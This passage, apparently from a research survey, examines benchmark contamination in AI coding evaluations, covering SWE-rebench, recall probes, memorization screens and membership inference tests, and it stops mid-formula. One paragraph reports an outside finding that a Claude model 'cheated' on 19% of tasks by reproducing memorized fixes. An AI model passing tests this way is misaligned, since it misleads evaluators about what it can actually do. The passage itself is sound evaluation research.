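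Microsoft has since broadened the benchmark. It used RepoLaunch to create sets for other programming languages and for Windows, as *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes.

### The SWE-rebench leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard's February 2026 set has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and the coding agent Junie tie for third at 62.8%. One task is worth 1.75 points, so the gap between first and third place is less than two tasks.

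In May the project added 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026), and the team said it would move from small monthly sets to larger batches. By June 25 the public collection had grown to 860 Python tasks, according to Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026). A July update added tasks in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks* reports that GLM-5.2 scored highest in that round, with 62.9%.

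The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between five runs on the same 57 tasks. A different set of 57 tasks could change the score much more. The model solved 34 of the tasks in every run and 17 in none, which implies a standard error of about 6 points for the choice of tasks. Its true resolve rate on bugs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 77%. Differences between models are more reliable because they all attempt the same tasks.

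Scores also change from month to month when the models don't. AI-Radar (2026) reported most of the January results below, and the rest come from the leaderboard:

| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
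| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

A reader who compared a new model's February score with an old model's January score could mistake a rise of 13 points or more for progress. Part of the rise may come from easier bugs. In February, SWE-rebench also removed its limit of 80 steps per task, dropped a worked example from the prompt and, for some tasks, began giving agents the names of the functions that the tests call. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

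Comparing models within the same month avoids this problem, but a small set of issues can still change their order. Kimi K2 Thinking was 5.9 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 in January and 1.1 points behind in February. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 barely changed, from 0.7 points to 0.9.

To make scores from different months comparable, the project could keep running a few old models on every new set of issues and measure how much their scores change, as in the difference-in-differences method. The models tested already overlap somewhat from month to month, since most stay for several months. But the project regularly retires older models, so no reference model covers the whole period.

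### How quickly new tasks age

Existing tasks may not be new to a model released later. GPT-5.4's version date is March 5, 2026, after the February window ended, so under the leaderboard's rule its training data might include any of the 57 tasks. GPT-5.2, whose training data could not have included the February fixes, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

Under this strict rule, safe tasks accumulate slowly. At February's rate of 57 a month, it would take almost seven months to collect the roughly 385 needed to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. Models rarely stay on the leaderboard that long. For example, the project added GPT-5.1-codex in January 2026 and retired it nine weeks later. A refreshed benchmark is therefore better for ranking current models on recent bugs than for measuring how much any one of them gained from exposure.

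Publishing the tasks shortens the time they remain useful for testing new models. Nebius releases each task's issue, fix and tests with a ready-made environment, so outsiders can check the results, but developers can also train on the tasks. Solutions by other agents also circulate. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* page draws on public records of an agent's attempts at 6,271 of the tasks. Other researchers use SWE-rebench as a source of supposedly unseen bugs, both to test whether models recall where a fix belongs and as a control for rewritten repositories. They have to recheck the bugs' dates against each new model's knowledge cutoff.

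Tasks can also become invalid over time, as users of SWE-bench-Live have reported to Microsoft. Microsoft recommends running the human fix three times before testing an agent and dropping any task on which the fix fails. Testers may then report the resolve rate on the tasks that still work on their own machines, so two published scores may cover slightly different sets of tasks.

### Separating training tasks from test tasks

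Nebius built the pipeline to supply tasks for both reinforcement learning and testing. The V2 collection has 32,079 training tasks in 20 languages, plus more than 120,000 tasks with descriptions that a model wrote from the pull request and its code. Those generated descriptions can reveal part of the answer. To measure this, Badertdinov and colleagues generated descriptions for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro and compared them with the benchmark's own descriptions. A language model judged that 23% of the generated descriptions added implementation details missing from the benchmark's.

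At first, the 294 evaluation tasks were part of the same public release as the 21,336 training tasks, so a developer who trained on the full release would have trained on the test. In July 2025 the project published the leaderboard tasks as a separate dataset, which Nebius still maintains. Developers can now remove those tasks from their training data, but they are not required to.

Dates separate the training and test tasks more firmly. The V2 training tasks end in 2025, so they contain no fixes from the 2026 test sets. A model trained on them can still learn the layout and test conventions of the same projects from older bugs. It also adapts to the kind of task that the pipeline selects, with an issue of a certain length and tests that run in a single container. Training on thousands of these tasks may therefore improve a model's results more on SWE-rebench than on the bugs its filters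 leave out.

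## Testing whether a model can recall the fix

Using new bugs keeps a benchmark free of contamination for a while, but testers still need another way to find out whether a model remembers the old ones. They can use a recall probe, a prompt that asks for details of a task without supplying them, such as which file the fix changed or how the fixed code reads. If a model gives details that it could not have inferred, they came from its training data. Most disputes about these probes are over how much a capable model could have inferred.

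### Naming the file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, researchers from Purdue University and Microsoft tested localization by giving ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name one file that needed changing, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched a path in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 got 76% right, and the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 60%.

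To judge whether such scores are suspicious, the researchers repeated the test on tasks that the models were less likely to have memorized. They used other tasks from the original SWE-bench, newer issues from the same projects, and issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The paper gives 53% as the highest score on those seven projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.

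Some issues give the answer away. In Verified, 27% of them reveal the path of a file that the fix changes. The researchers therefore also scored the models on only the issues that contain no file paths or import statements. Averaging the charted results over the ten models gives:

| Task set | Tasks | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
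| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The researchers conclude that the models have memorized particular tasks and are also unusually familiar with the 12 SWE-bench projects. The averages support only the first conclusion. Accuracy is 17 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on SWE-bench Verified, but about the same on issues from other projects as on those newer issues. If the models were unusually familiar with the SWE-bench projects, they should have done better on new issues there than on issues from NumPy or pandas. They may, however, be very familiar with all of these projects.

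The 17-point fall could occur even if the models had not memorized the tasks. Newer issues can involve files that developers added or moved after the models' training, so a model trained on an old version of the project will name the wrong path. A model trained on the project's code can also locate the file for an older issue more easily, even if its training data did not include the bug. For example, the title of the username bug includes `UsernameValidator`, from which anyone familiar with Django's layout would guess `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, the correct file.

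The models scored even lower on two other sets, but those are poor comparisons. One consists of refactoring tasks whose instructions average 15 tokens, versus 451 for a Verified issue. The other uses a different programming language, C#.

### When one correct file is enough

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, made the test harder by asking for every file that the fix changes. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Verified, on 500 issues from five projects in a collection called BeetleBox, and on SWE-rebench tasks from January and September 2025. In half of the runs, the models also received a list of the project's files, though not their contents. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

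| Task set | All files, issue only | All files, with file list | At least one file, issue only | At least one file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65.0% | 76.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 21.0% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January (109) | 17.4% | 43.1% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September (50) | 12.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that the task should be logically impossible with so little information, so the models have probably seen Verified in training. In the first column of results, the model did about four to five times as well on Verified as on the other sets, which seems to support this strongly. But in the last column, it did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on both, at 81.7% and 82.4%.

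The number of files in each fix is probably part of the explanation. When Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file, it named all of them about 90% of the time on Verified, 50% on the January tasks and 30% on BeetleBox. These shares hardly changed when the model got the file list. One would expect this if most Verified fixes touch a single file and many fixes in the other sets touch several. The paper doesn't report how many files the fixes touch, so the scores for naming all files can't be compared across the sets.

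The rest of the gap depends heavily on whether the model is given the file list. SWE-rebench draws on many small projects, and a model can't name a path in a project whose layout it has never learned. Claude 3.5 went from 34.9% to 87.2% on the January tasks when given the list, so it could usually tell from the issue which file was at fault but lacked knowledge of the project. That knowledge also comes from training, but it helps much less in a normal test, where an agent can list the files itself.

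With the list, the model still scored about ten points lower on the September tasks than on Verified, but with only 50 tasks that gap is about 1.5 standard errors. The deficit on BeetleBox is too large to be due to chance, but those issues come from different projects, and the study doesn't separate the effect of prior exposure from the effect of difficulty. The newer issues in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* are better evidence because they at least come from the same projects as the old ones.

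### Writing the code from memory

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tests memory of the code itself by cutting out every function that the gold patch changes. Each model receives the rest of the file, the issue and the names of the missing functions, and has to write those functions in full. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the real, fixed code. Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

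Most of a changed function is usually old code that the fix leaves alone, so a high score may only show that the model knows the file. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the overlap with the buggy version:

Δ = overlap(model's code, fixed function) − overlap(model's code, buggy function)

A model that remembers the fix should have a positive Δ. The differences were small. On the older Python tasks, OpenAI's models were mostly less than two points closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code, and the Claude models were closer by somewhat more. On the newer issues, six of the eight models were closer to the buggy code, as expected if they had trained on it before anyone fixed it. These results suggest some memory of fixes, but most of Claude Opus 4's 34.9% must come from code that the fix left unchanged.

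In another experiment, each model received only the lines just above a change, with no description of the bug, and had to continue the code. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. Claude Opus 4 did so for 31.6% of Verified tasks, GPT-4.1 for 17.4% and o3-mini for 11.7%.

This tests recall more directly because the model has no bug report to reason from. But a changed passage can be a single predictable line, and a fix with several passages gives the model several chances to match one. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so they didn't measure how often models match fixes they can't have seen. If that rate were 10%, most of o3-mini's matches would not be evidence of recall.

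### OpenAI's search for remembered fixes

OpenAI took a more aggressive approach in February 2026 and had one model interrogate others about every task in Verified. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, the procedure ran as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's label, issue text, gold patch and tests.
2. It wrote a prompt meant to draw out what the target model remembered. It could change the target's general instructions, the question itself and the prefill, which is text placed at the start of the target's answer for it to continue.
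3. A judge model read the answer, assessed how much new information about the task it contained, and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. GPT-5 adjusted its approach and tried again, over 15 turns.
5. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed by hand the examples that they published.

One of those examples is django__django-11451, in which Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username. GPT-5's prompt contained the task's label and a fragment of the issue saying that the code shouldn't make a query "when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and produced the two lines that the real fix adds:

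```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The fragment doesn't mention passwords, so the second half of the condition is good evidence of memory. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 remembered the wording of the fix better than its position and put the lines in the wrong place. Django lets a site identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and looks for that value when `username` is empty. The real fix comes after this lookup, but GPT-5.2 put its check before it, which would stop people from logging in on those sites.

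The Claude example is weaker. When asked about a change to Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function, and quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word. But the gold patch only deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's source before the fix. A model trained on an old copy of the project could have quoted them without seeing the fix. An agent working on the task could also read them in the source.

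Gemini's recall of the username fix from the label alone is the most convincing of the three. The model also wrote out what it presented as the bug report, but it gave the proposed pattern as the one Django merged, which starts with `^`, whereas Grosse had proposed `\A`. Gemini probably recalled the merged code and reconstructed the report from it.

The safeguards against leaks are sensible, but a model that has the answer and 15 attempts can easily give hints accidentally, and the check for hints relies on another model. It would have helped if OpenAI had run the same procedure on a control set of bugs fixed after the target models were trained, and counted how many were rated strong. Its closest comparison is a run on SWE-bench Pro, where it found cases that were "significantly rarer and less egregious" and no complete word-for-word gold patch.

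OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 Verified tasks produced a strong case for any model. It says only that every model reproduced fixes or issue details for "certain tasks", which could mean five tasks or 300. The experiment therefore establishes that all three models had trained on at least some of this material, but not how much of the benchmark they can reproduce.

Recall testing also can't show how much memory raised the models' scores. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't publish separate resolve rates for remembered and other tasks. It nevertheless stopped reporting Verified scores because of the recall results and the flawed tests, and asked other developers to stop too. Anthropic continued to report them. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, with no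 entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Solving the same task five times

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, looked for signs of memory in how a model solves a task rather than in what it says when asked. The idea is that a model reciting a fix will write the same patch every time, while a model working out a solution will vary. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified tasks, five times each in separate sessions, with the full issue text but no code. The contamination score for each task is

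*CS* = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *σ*)

Here *g* is the five patches' average similarity to the gold patch, *d* is how much they differ from each other, and *σ* is how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. All three run from 0 to 1. Song treated scores of 0.6 or more as signs of contamination.

| Task | Suspected beforehand | Similarity to gold patch | Variation between patches | Score |
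|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | yes | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| django-11099 | yes | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| astropy-7606 | no | 0.283 | 0.002 | 0.641 |
| pytest-7571 | no | 0.414 | 0.581 | 0.529 |
| astropy-13236 | yes | 0.297 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| The other four | no | 0.093–0.394 | 0.557–0.714 | 0.368–0.457 |

Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean tasks, with a *p*-value of about 0.012, but used the scores to decide the groups. Song moved astropy-13236 to the clean group because it scored low, and astropy-7606 to the contaminated group because it scored high. Dividing any list of scores at a threshold produces a perfect separation. With the labels Song assigned beforehand, the same test gives a *p*-value of about 0.05.

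The formula also gives too much weight to consistency, so in practice the score mainly measures whether a model repeats itself. Five identical patches earn 0.5 points whatever they contain, and then need a similarity of only 0.2 to the gold patch to reach the threshold. Eight of the nine tasks had at least that much similarity.

A model may repeat itself because the fix is short and obvious. Both of the high-scoring Django tasks have two-line fixes, and in django-11099, the username bug, the issue text contains a working solution. Song's control tasks were ones that most agents fail, so more variation is natural. Claude answered the two Django tasks in about five seconds, with no analysis, and took 16 to 22 seconds on the tasks that Song judged clean. This difference is also ambiguous, because a two-line patch takes less time to write.

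The method might still work with better controls, such as easy two-line fixes made after the model's cutoff. Song plans a larger test with 30 tasks. The result for astropy-13236 adds to OpenAI's findings. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the deleted code for this task, yet Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions and none of them passed the tests. Opus 4.6 is a newer model, so the comparison isn't exact, but being able to quote a project's old code apparently doesn't guarantee a correct fix.

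### What a matching patch can show

Testers can also look for memory in ordinary benchmark runs by comparing an agent's patches with the gold patches. How much a match means depends on how likely a model would be to write the same patch without having seen it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of exposure after a match = odds before × *P*(match | exposed) / *P*(match | not exposed)

Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model did or didn't train on a fix. With invented match rates for two kinds of fix, the results are:

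| Fix | Exposed models match | Unexposed models match | Chance of exposure after a match | Chance of exposure after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious line | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Ten lines with an unusual comment | 20% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 44% |

A match on the obvious line proves little, because many programmers would write it, whereas a match on the ten lines is almost conclusive. If the model writes something else, the tester learns little in either case, because models that have seen a fix often don't reproduce it exactly. A model may remember only the right file, or a single name such as `edit_only`, and write the rest itself. It may also have trained on another agent's solution, which would look nothing like the gold patch.

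A match with the real fix is the strongest evidence of recall when it involves details, such as names and file paths, that neither the issue nor the existing code supplies. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a tool that finds tests which depend on such details. These tests affect 25 of the 98 graded tasks in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. Ding built the tool to find unfair tests, but testers could also use it to identify where a match is hardest to explain as inference.

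*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses patch similarity to argue that a new benchmark from Scale AI is largely free of memorized solutions. The benchmark's 70 refactoring tasks ask agents to reorganize code without changing its behavior, and their gold patches come from real merged pull requests. For passing solutions, the researchers measured the Jaccard similarity between the lines the agent added and those the gold patch added. It averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, the averages were only about 0.1.

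The team underestimates the overlap in the refactoring patches when it reads the figures as meaning that a third to a half of the added lines are shared. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared lines by the number of lines that appear in either patch, so for two patches of equal length, 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines are the same, and 0.35 means about half. This overlap doesn't necessarily show that the model recalled the fix, because refactoring often means moving existing lines, and two programmers who move the same function will add the same lines.

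Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a model reciting solutions would produce a cluster of patches with a similarity near 1. Looking for that cluster is a good test, but the averages they publish can't show whether one exists. An average of 0.51 could mean that every patch was half similar or that half the patches were near copies. They acknowledge that the check doesn't rule out contamination.

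### Scores without the suspicious tasks

Anthropic has also recalculated scores without the tasks that its models may have memorized. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report published with the model in April 2026, describes the method. A Claude model compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the submitted patch came from memory. It looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and is instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looks for copied comments. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models being compared, the task counts as suspicious for all of them.

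Nobody knows the right probability at which to exclude a task, so Anthropic recalculated the scores at every threshold. At 0.7, which it chose as a strict setting, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. On the full benchmarks, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on the multilingual version. Removing those tasks shrank its lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

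The results still suggest that Mythos Preview did unusually well on the flagged tasks. If the whole 3.5 points applied to Verified, for example, Mythos Preview must have led Claude Opus 4.6 by at least 33 points on the flagged tasks and by 9.6 on the rest. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models didn't solve.

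But the screen would produce some of this difference even without any memorization. A patch that closely resembles the gold patch will normally pass, so when the screen flags a task because of Mythos Preview's own patch, Mythos Preview has usually solved that task. Removing these tasks will tend to shrink its lead.

The screen can also miss memorization that leaves no trace in the patch's wording, and the Claude model's accuracy as an auditor is unknown. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. The screen would be right to flag this patch as memorized, but the model might well have passed without recalling the reference solution.

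Anthropic's result is good evidence that recited fixes account for only a small part of Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor. It is weaker evidence about the models' scores, because both models could have gained from exposure in ways the screen can't detect. The published 93.9% on Verified includes the flagged tasks.

An outside test suggests that recall remained common in a later model. Endor Labs, a security company, ran Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks from its own benchmark and judged that the model had cheated on 38 of them (19%). The company attributes almost all of these cases to memorized fixes from the original projects and says that no prompt instruction can prevent this. The rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 8% to 15%, because the tasks and criteria differ.

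### Publishing the checks with the score

Developers mostly mention these problems in footnotes. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives two examples from spring 2026. OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorization screens flag some tasks in three versions of SWE-bench.

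Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail describing how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also show a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, such as the one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without saying what the benchmark contains.

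The proposal would fix a gap in OpenAI's retirement of Verified. OpenAI published its conclusion but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate any model's score with the contaminated tasks excluded. Anthropic's method shows that excluding them is practical, at least for a company with access to all the patches.

A second score can mislead, though, if the choice of clean tasks depends on the agent's answers. Suppose an agent solves 400 of 500 tasks, and a screen removes 50 of the solved tasks because the agent's patches look like the gold patches. The score drops from 80% to 77.8% (350 of 450), even if the agent worked out all 50 fixes without recalling them. Testers can avoid this by choosing the cleaner tasks without looking at the agent's patches, for example by the date of the fix. They would also have to use the same subset for every model, since scores on different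 tasks can't be used to rank models.

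## Statistical tests for training exposure

Recall probes examine what a model writes, so they miss anything it learned in training but doesn't reproduce. Membership inference tests use statistics to judge whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, and the tests look for that rise. Papers often call these tests "attacks" because privacy researchers use them to check whether a model reveals private data.

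### Four scores from token probabilities

A model assigns each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. All four common tests start from the negative logarithm of that probability:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = −log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a value of 0.1, and a token with a probability of 0.05 gets 3.0. The tests combine these values in different ways, and each treats a low score as a sign that the text was in the training data:

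- The loss is the average over all *N* tokens, *L* = (1/*N*) Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>. It is the logarithm of perplexity.
- The zlib ratio is *L* / *z*, where *z* is the size of the text after compression with the program zlib. Repetitive text is easy for any model to predict, but it also compresses well, so dividing by *z* corrects for this.
- The reference comparison is *L*<sub>target</sub> − *L*<sub>reference</sub>, where the second loss comes from another model. If a text is simply easy, both losses should be low.
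- Min-K% is (1/*E*) Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>, summed over only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, where *E* is the number of those tokens.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a seen text contains fewer. They found that *k* = 20 worked best.

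Min-K% is appealing for code because it uses unlikely tokens and skips predictable ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* that much of a program follows from grammar. In Python, `in` is likely to come after `for`, whether or not the model has seen the file. In the function `def add(a, b): return a + b`, Min-K% would use tokens such as the name `add`.

### Why the tests often fail

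Researchers usually judge these tests by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher familiarity score to a random text from the training data than to a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for the loss. Their seen texts were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and their unseen texts were pages about events from 2023 onward. A test could do well on these texts just by separating old topics from new ones, since a model trained before 2023 will also be worse at predicting new names and topics.

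Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed that clue by taking seen and unseen texts from the training and test portions of the Pile, which cover the same sources and period. On a model with 12 billion parameters, the four tests scored between 0.51 and 0.56. One reason for the low scores is that developers usually train a model on each text only about once, which has little detectable effect. The tests worked better on models trained on the same data several times.

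Code from GitHub was the exception, with an AUC of 0.69 for the zlib ratio. This is better than chance, but the test would still rank an unseen file above a seen one in almost a third of pairs. The meaning of "unseen" is also unclear for code, because on average 77% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen GitHub files also occurred somewhere in the training data, compared with about a third for Wikipedia.

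The tests are also sensitive to small edits. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts that the models had trained on, the tests classified the edited texts as unseen, often with more confidence than they did texts that really were unseen. This is a problem for bug fixes, because the file in a training snapshot often differs from the benchmark's version by years of other changes.

Later results have not been much better. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.62 for both the loss and Min-K%, and 0.53 for the reference comparison, on its shortest texts across five open models. After paraphrasing, the AUCs for the loss and Min-K% fell to 0.58.

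In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that the tests work on language models only when a tester combines evidence from many documents. A tester might therefore be able to tell that a model trained on Django, which has thousands of files, but not whether it saw one particular fix.

### One-word patches and closed models

The Astropy fix that replaces `1` with `right` shows how small the signal from a patch can be. Suppose a tester scores a 500-token stretch of the corrected file. A model that remembers the fix might give `right` a probability of 0.9, and a model that doesn't might give it 0.05. These invented probabilities are far apart, but they change the average loss by only

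(3.00 − 0.11) / 500 ≈ 0.006

Ordinary files differ by much more. For example, the open model StarCoder2 has an average loss of 0.58 on one set of Java files and 0.85 on another, a gap more than 40 times as large. Min-K% with *k* = 20 averages over 100 tokens instead of 500, so the word can move the score by at most 0.03. Wu and colleagues ran the standard tests on this patch and got nearly identical scores before and after the change.

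A capable model may give `right` a high probability because it is the correct code, so a high probability for the changed word alone is not good evidence of exposure.

Most leading models also don't provide the token probabilities these tests need. Yi and Li (2026) explain in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* that companies selling access to a model typically return only the text it generates. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. Min-K% needs more than that because it depends on the least likely tokens. The study could not use probability-based tests on Claude 3 at all.

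Researchers have started to work around the missing probabilities. Yi and Li's method compares texts that a model generates, and *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the probabilities from generated text. The second study includes tests on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. In principle, if a word appears in 30 of 100 continuations, its probability is about 0.3. But a word with a probability of one in a thousand would take thousands of continuations to measure, and a one-word patch would still barely change the total.

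### Early evidence from Defects4J

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, were the first to use these methods on well-known bug benchmarks. They measured the loss of nine open models on the corrected version of each file that a fix had changed. They also gave each model the code up to various points in a file and counted how often it produced the next five tokens exactly. For comparison, they used 250 Java and 250 Python files from projects created in 2024.

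| Model | Loss, Defects4J | Loss, new Java files | Five tokens correct, Defects4J | Five tokens correct, new Java files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 | 0.77 | 64% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |

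CodeGen-Multi, whose training data ended in 2022, had clearly memorized much of this code. Given the start of one corrected function, it reproduced the next 12 lines exactly, including the comment "assume 3 matches". The newer models show weaker signs of memorization, and Ramos and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 shows limited leakage.

That conclusion depends on which code Defects4J is compared with. Llama 3.1 70B's loss was 1.3 times as high on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023, as on Defects4J. Its loss on the new Java files was 1.9 times as high as on Defects4J, compared with 1.5 times for StarCoder2. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training exposure, because the newer code may also differ in style or difficulty.

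The study measures familiarity with whole files. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on the buggy version of a file would also have a low loss. Their results are good evidence that the models had trained on the Defects4J projects, but weaker evidence that the models had learned the fixes.

A high loss doesn't rule out exposure either. StarCoder2 trained on The Stack v2, and the version that Ramos and colleagues checked contained 11 of the 12 SWE-bench projects. Yet the model's loss was higher on files from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, than on the new Python files (0.74 versus 0.68). Based on loss alone, someone would have concluded that the SWE-bench files were the unseen ones.

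### Does a low repair rate show little memorization?

Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, make a simpler argument that memorization of Defects4J solutions must be limited. Their debugging system assigns more agents to harder bugs, and its best repair rate on the benchmark was 32.5%. They reason that models that had memorized the solutions should have near-perfect repair rates.

The result does rule out a model that can recite every fix on demand. But memorization is rarely all or nothing, and the rate doesn't show how many of the successful repairs relied on it. Suppose a model could fix 10% of the bugs without any exposure, and exposure lets it fix a quarter of the rest. Its repair rate would be

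10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5%

More than two thirds of its successes would then come from exposure.

The paper's other results also undermine the argument that a low repair rate shows limited memorization. The same models fixed 6.8% to 10.7% of the bugs with a plain prompt and 22.1% to 32.5% inside the new system. Their training data was the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect how much they had memorized. The repair rate depends heavily on how well the system uses what the model learned in training.

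Majdoub and colleagues also argue that memorization wouldn't produce such consistent gains over simpler setups, but it could. A system that makes several attempts and checks them gives a model more chances to recall a fix, as well as more chances to work one out.

Finally, they cite earlier findings that Llama 3 and Mistral models have a low risk of leakage, but later work casts doubt on this for Llama. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) rewrote Defects4J bugs without changing how the code behaves. On bugs it could originally solve, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate dropped from 35.1% to 19.1%, the largest fall among seven models. Rewritten code may be harder to repair for reasons other than memorization, but for the four open models the team could check, success rates tended to fall most on the bugs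 where the models' loss had been lowest.

### BenchChecker's first stage

Wu and colleagues designed BenchChecker for models that return only text. Its first stage tests whether a model trained on a project at all, and its second uses the project's history to work out whether the training data would have contained the fix.

The first stage asks the model to complete snippets from the project. A useful snippet has to meet three conditions:

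- It repeats within the project, since models memorize repeated text more easily. BenchChecker looks for copied blocks of code, duplicated text such as license notices, and words that often occur together.
- The missing word is rare in other projects. Otherwise, the model could have learned it elsewhere.
- The text before the missing word doesn't give it away. A small language model checks this by trying to predict the word, and BenchChecker favors words that it finds hard.

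In one project, for example, `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` repeatedly appear together. BenchChecker gives the model the code that precedes `enableTypeCheck`, collects possible continuations, and counts a hit if any of them contains that exact word.

Even a model that never saw the project will get some hits by luck. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of a lucky hit on one snippet. If a model gets *k* hits out of *n*, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

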